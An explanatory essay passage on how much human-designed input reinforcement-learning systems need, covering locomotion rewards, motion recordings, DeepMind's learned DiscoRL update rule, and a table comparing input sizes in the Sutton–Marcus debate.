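The measurements that improved Swift's simulator record how a drone and its sensors behave. They are real-world data but, unlike AlphaStar's replays, not human data, because they don't record anyone's choices about how to race. Such measurements can correct errors in a simulator's physics, while recordings of expert pilots would help only indirectly.

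Researchers have long trained walking robots with rewards of 20 or more terms, covering posture, joint angles and foot placement. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) uses a much shorter list, whose main terms reward following a commanded speed and staying upright. Two models of humanoid robot learned to walk over rough ground this way, in a simulator with varied physics to prepare them for the real world.

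A robot may walk reliably but unnaturally. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) notes that reward alone often produces such movement, and uses motion recordings to correct it. One network learns to tell the robot's movements from recorded ones, and the robot earns reward for movements that the network can't distinguish. *T-GMP* (2026) reports that adding such a reward also makes the exact weights of the other reward terms matter less. A robot doesn't need the recordings to stay upright, but they again replace part of the reward design, because it is hard to write down what makes a walk look human.

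### A learning rule that people did not write

Rewards and simulators change from task to task, but most of these systems share a few learning rules, such as the policy gradient, that people worked out over decades. DeepMind's DiscoRL also replaces part of this knowledge with a network trained to decide how an agent should update itself (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025, *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*).

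DiscoRL has two levels of learning. An agent with weights θ plays a game and makes predictions about what will happen. A second network, with weights η, looks at the agent's experience and sets targets for its policy and predictions, and the agent adjusts θ towards them. The outer level changes η so that agents trained this way earn more reward:

$$\max_\eta \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{environments}}\left[J(\theta_\eta)\right]$$

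Here θ_η are the weights an agent ends up with under rule η, and J is its expected reward. A good rule has to work for many agents in many environments, so the outer level learns from a population of agents.

A hand-written rule usually has the agent predict its total future reward. Oh and colleagues did not define most of the predictions for the second network in advance. They found that these predictions came to contain information about large rewards ahead and about how uncertain the agent's future choices would be.

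The rule learned from 57 Atari games beat the best hand-designed rules on those games. *Paper Notes* (2026), an online summary of the work, reports a score of 13.86 for the learned rule. This is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is the human tester's level. The rule also worked on games that weren't used to learn it, including the dungeon game NetHack. A version learned from a more varied set of environments was stronger still.

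This supports Sutton's expectation that computation will take over more of what researchers now design. But people still wrote the games and their scoring, chose the form of both networks, and decided that the rule should work by setting targets. They also needed an existing, hand-designed method to improve η. Once DiscoRL has found a rule, other agents can use it without repeating the search, but someone still has to define a reward for each agent.

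### Comparing the size of what people put in

Sutton's side can point out how little people write compared with what the systems learn. The rough sizes differ enormously:

| Human input | System | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of Go | AlphaGo Zero | About a page |
| Reward table | OpenAI Five | 21 weights and a few formulas |
| Reward terms | Gigaflow | Nine terms, about a dozen adjustable numbers |
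| Recorded driving | Cornelisse and colleagues' cars | 30 minutes, about 18,000 decisions |
| Game code | OpenAI Five | Hundreds of thousands of lines |
| Human replays | AlphaStar | 971,000 games, about 18 years of play |
| Human text | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 14.8 trillion tokens |

Reading the last item nonstop at 250 words a minute would take more than 80,000 years. A table of 21 weights looks negligible by comparison. Gigaflow's cars learned to merge and make three-point turns, though the reward has no term for either.

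Those who share Marcus's view can answer that short inputs may be the hardest to get right. OpenAI Five's reward table fits on one page, but so would thousands of other possible tables, and people who knew the game chose this one. The table's length doesn't reflect the effort behind that choice, just as Gigaflow's nine reward terms don't reflect the hours spent watching crashes.

The amount of human data is a poor measure of its usefulness, partly because large datasets repeat themselves. Cornelisse and colleagues' cars gained little more from 30 hours of driving data than from 30 minutes. Yet a single bit telling a driver which side of the road to use can decide whether the driver succeeds at all. The rules of Go are also short, but in principle they determine the best move in every position. A beginner who has read them still plays terribly, because most of the work lies in finding out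 what follows from them. A computer can do that by playing.

A better test is whether more practice could replace the human input. It could partly replace OpenAI Five's reward table, since the agent still learned to beat a bot from wins and losses alone. In Generals.io, the advantage from reward shaping shrank as training went on. In both cases the designers' input mostly saved computing time, which fits Sutton's view well.

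Practice can't replace a definition of success, though. If nobody rewards a car for stopping at an empty junction, it can drive another billion kilometres without learning to do it. This problem is easy to miss in games because their rules already define winning. In driving, designers could express the most important conventions in a few reward terms, and half an hour of recordings supplied others that are harder to state. Human text records an enormous number of conventions, including what each word means, and nobody knows how to write them all as rewards.
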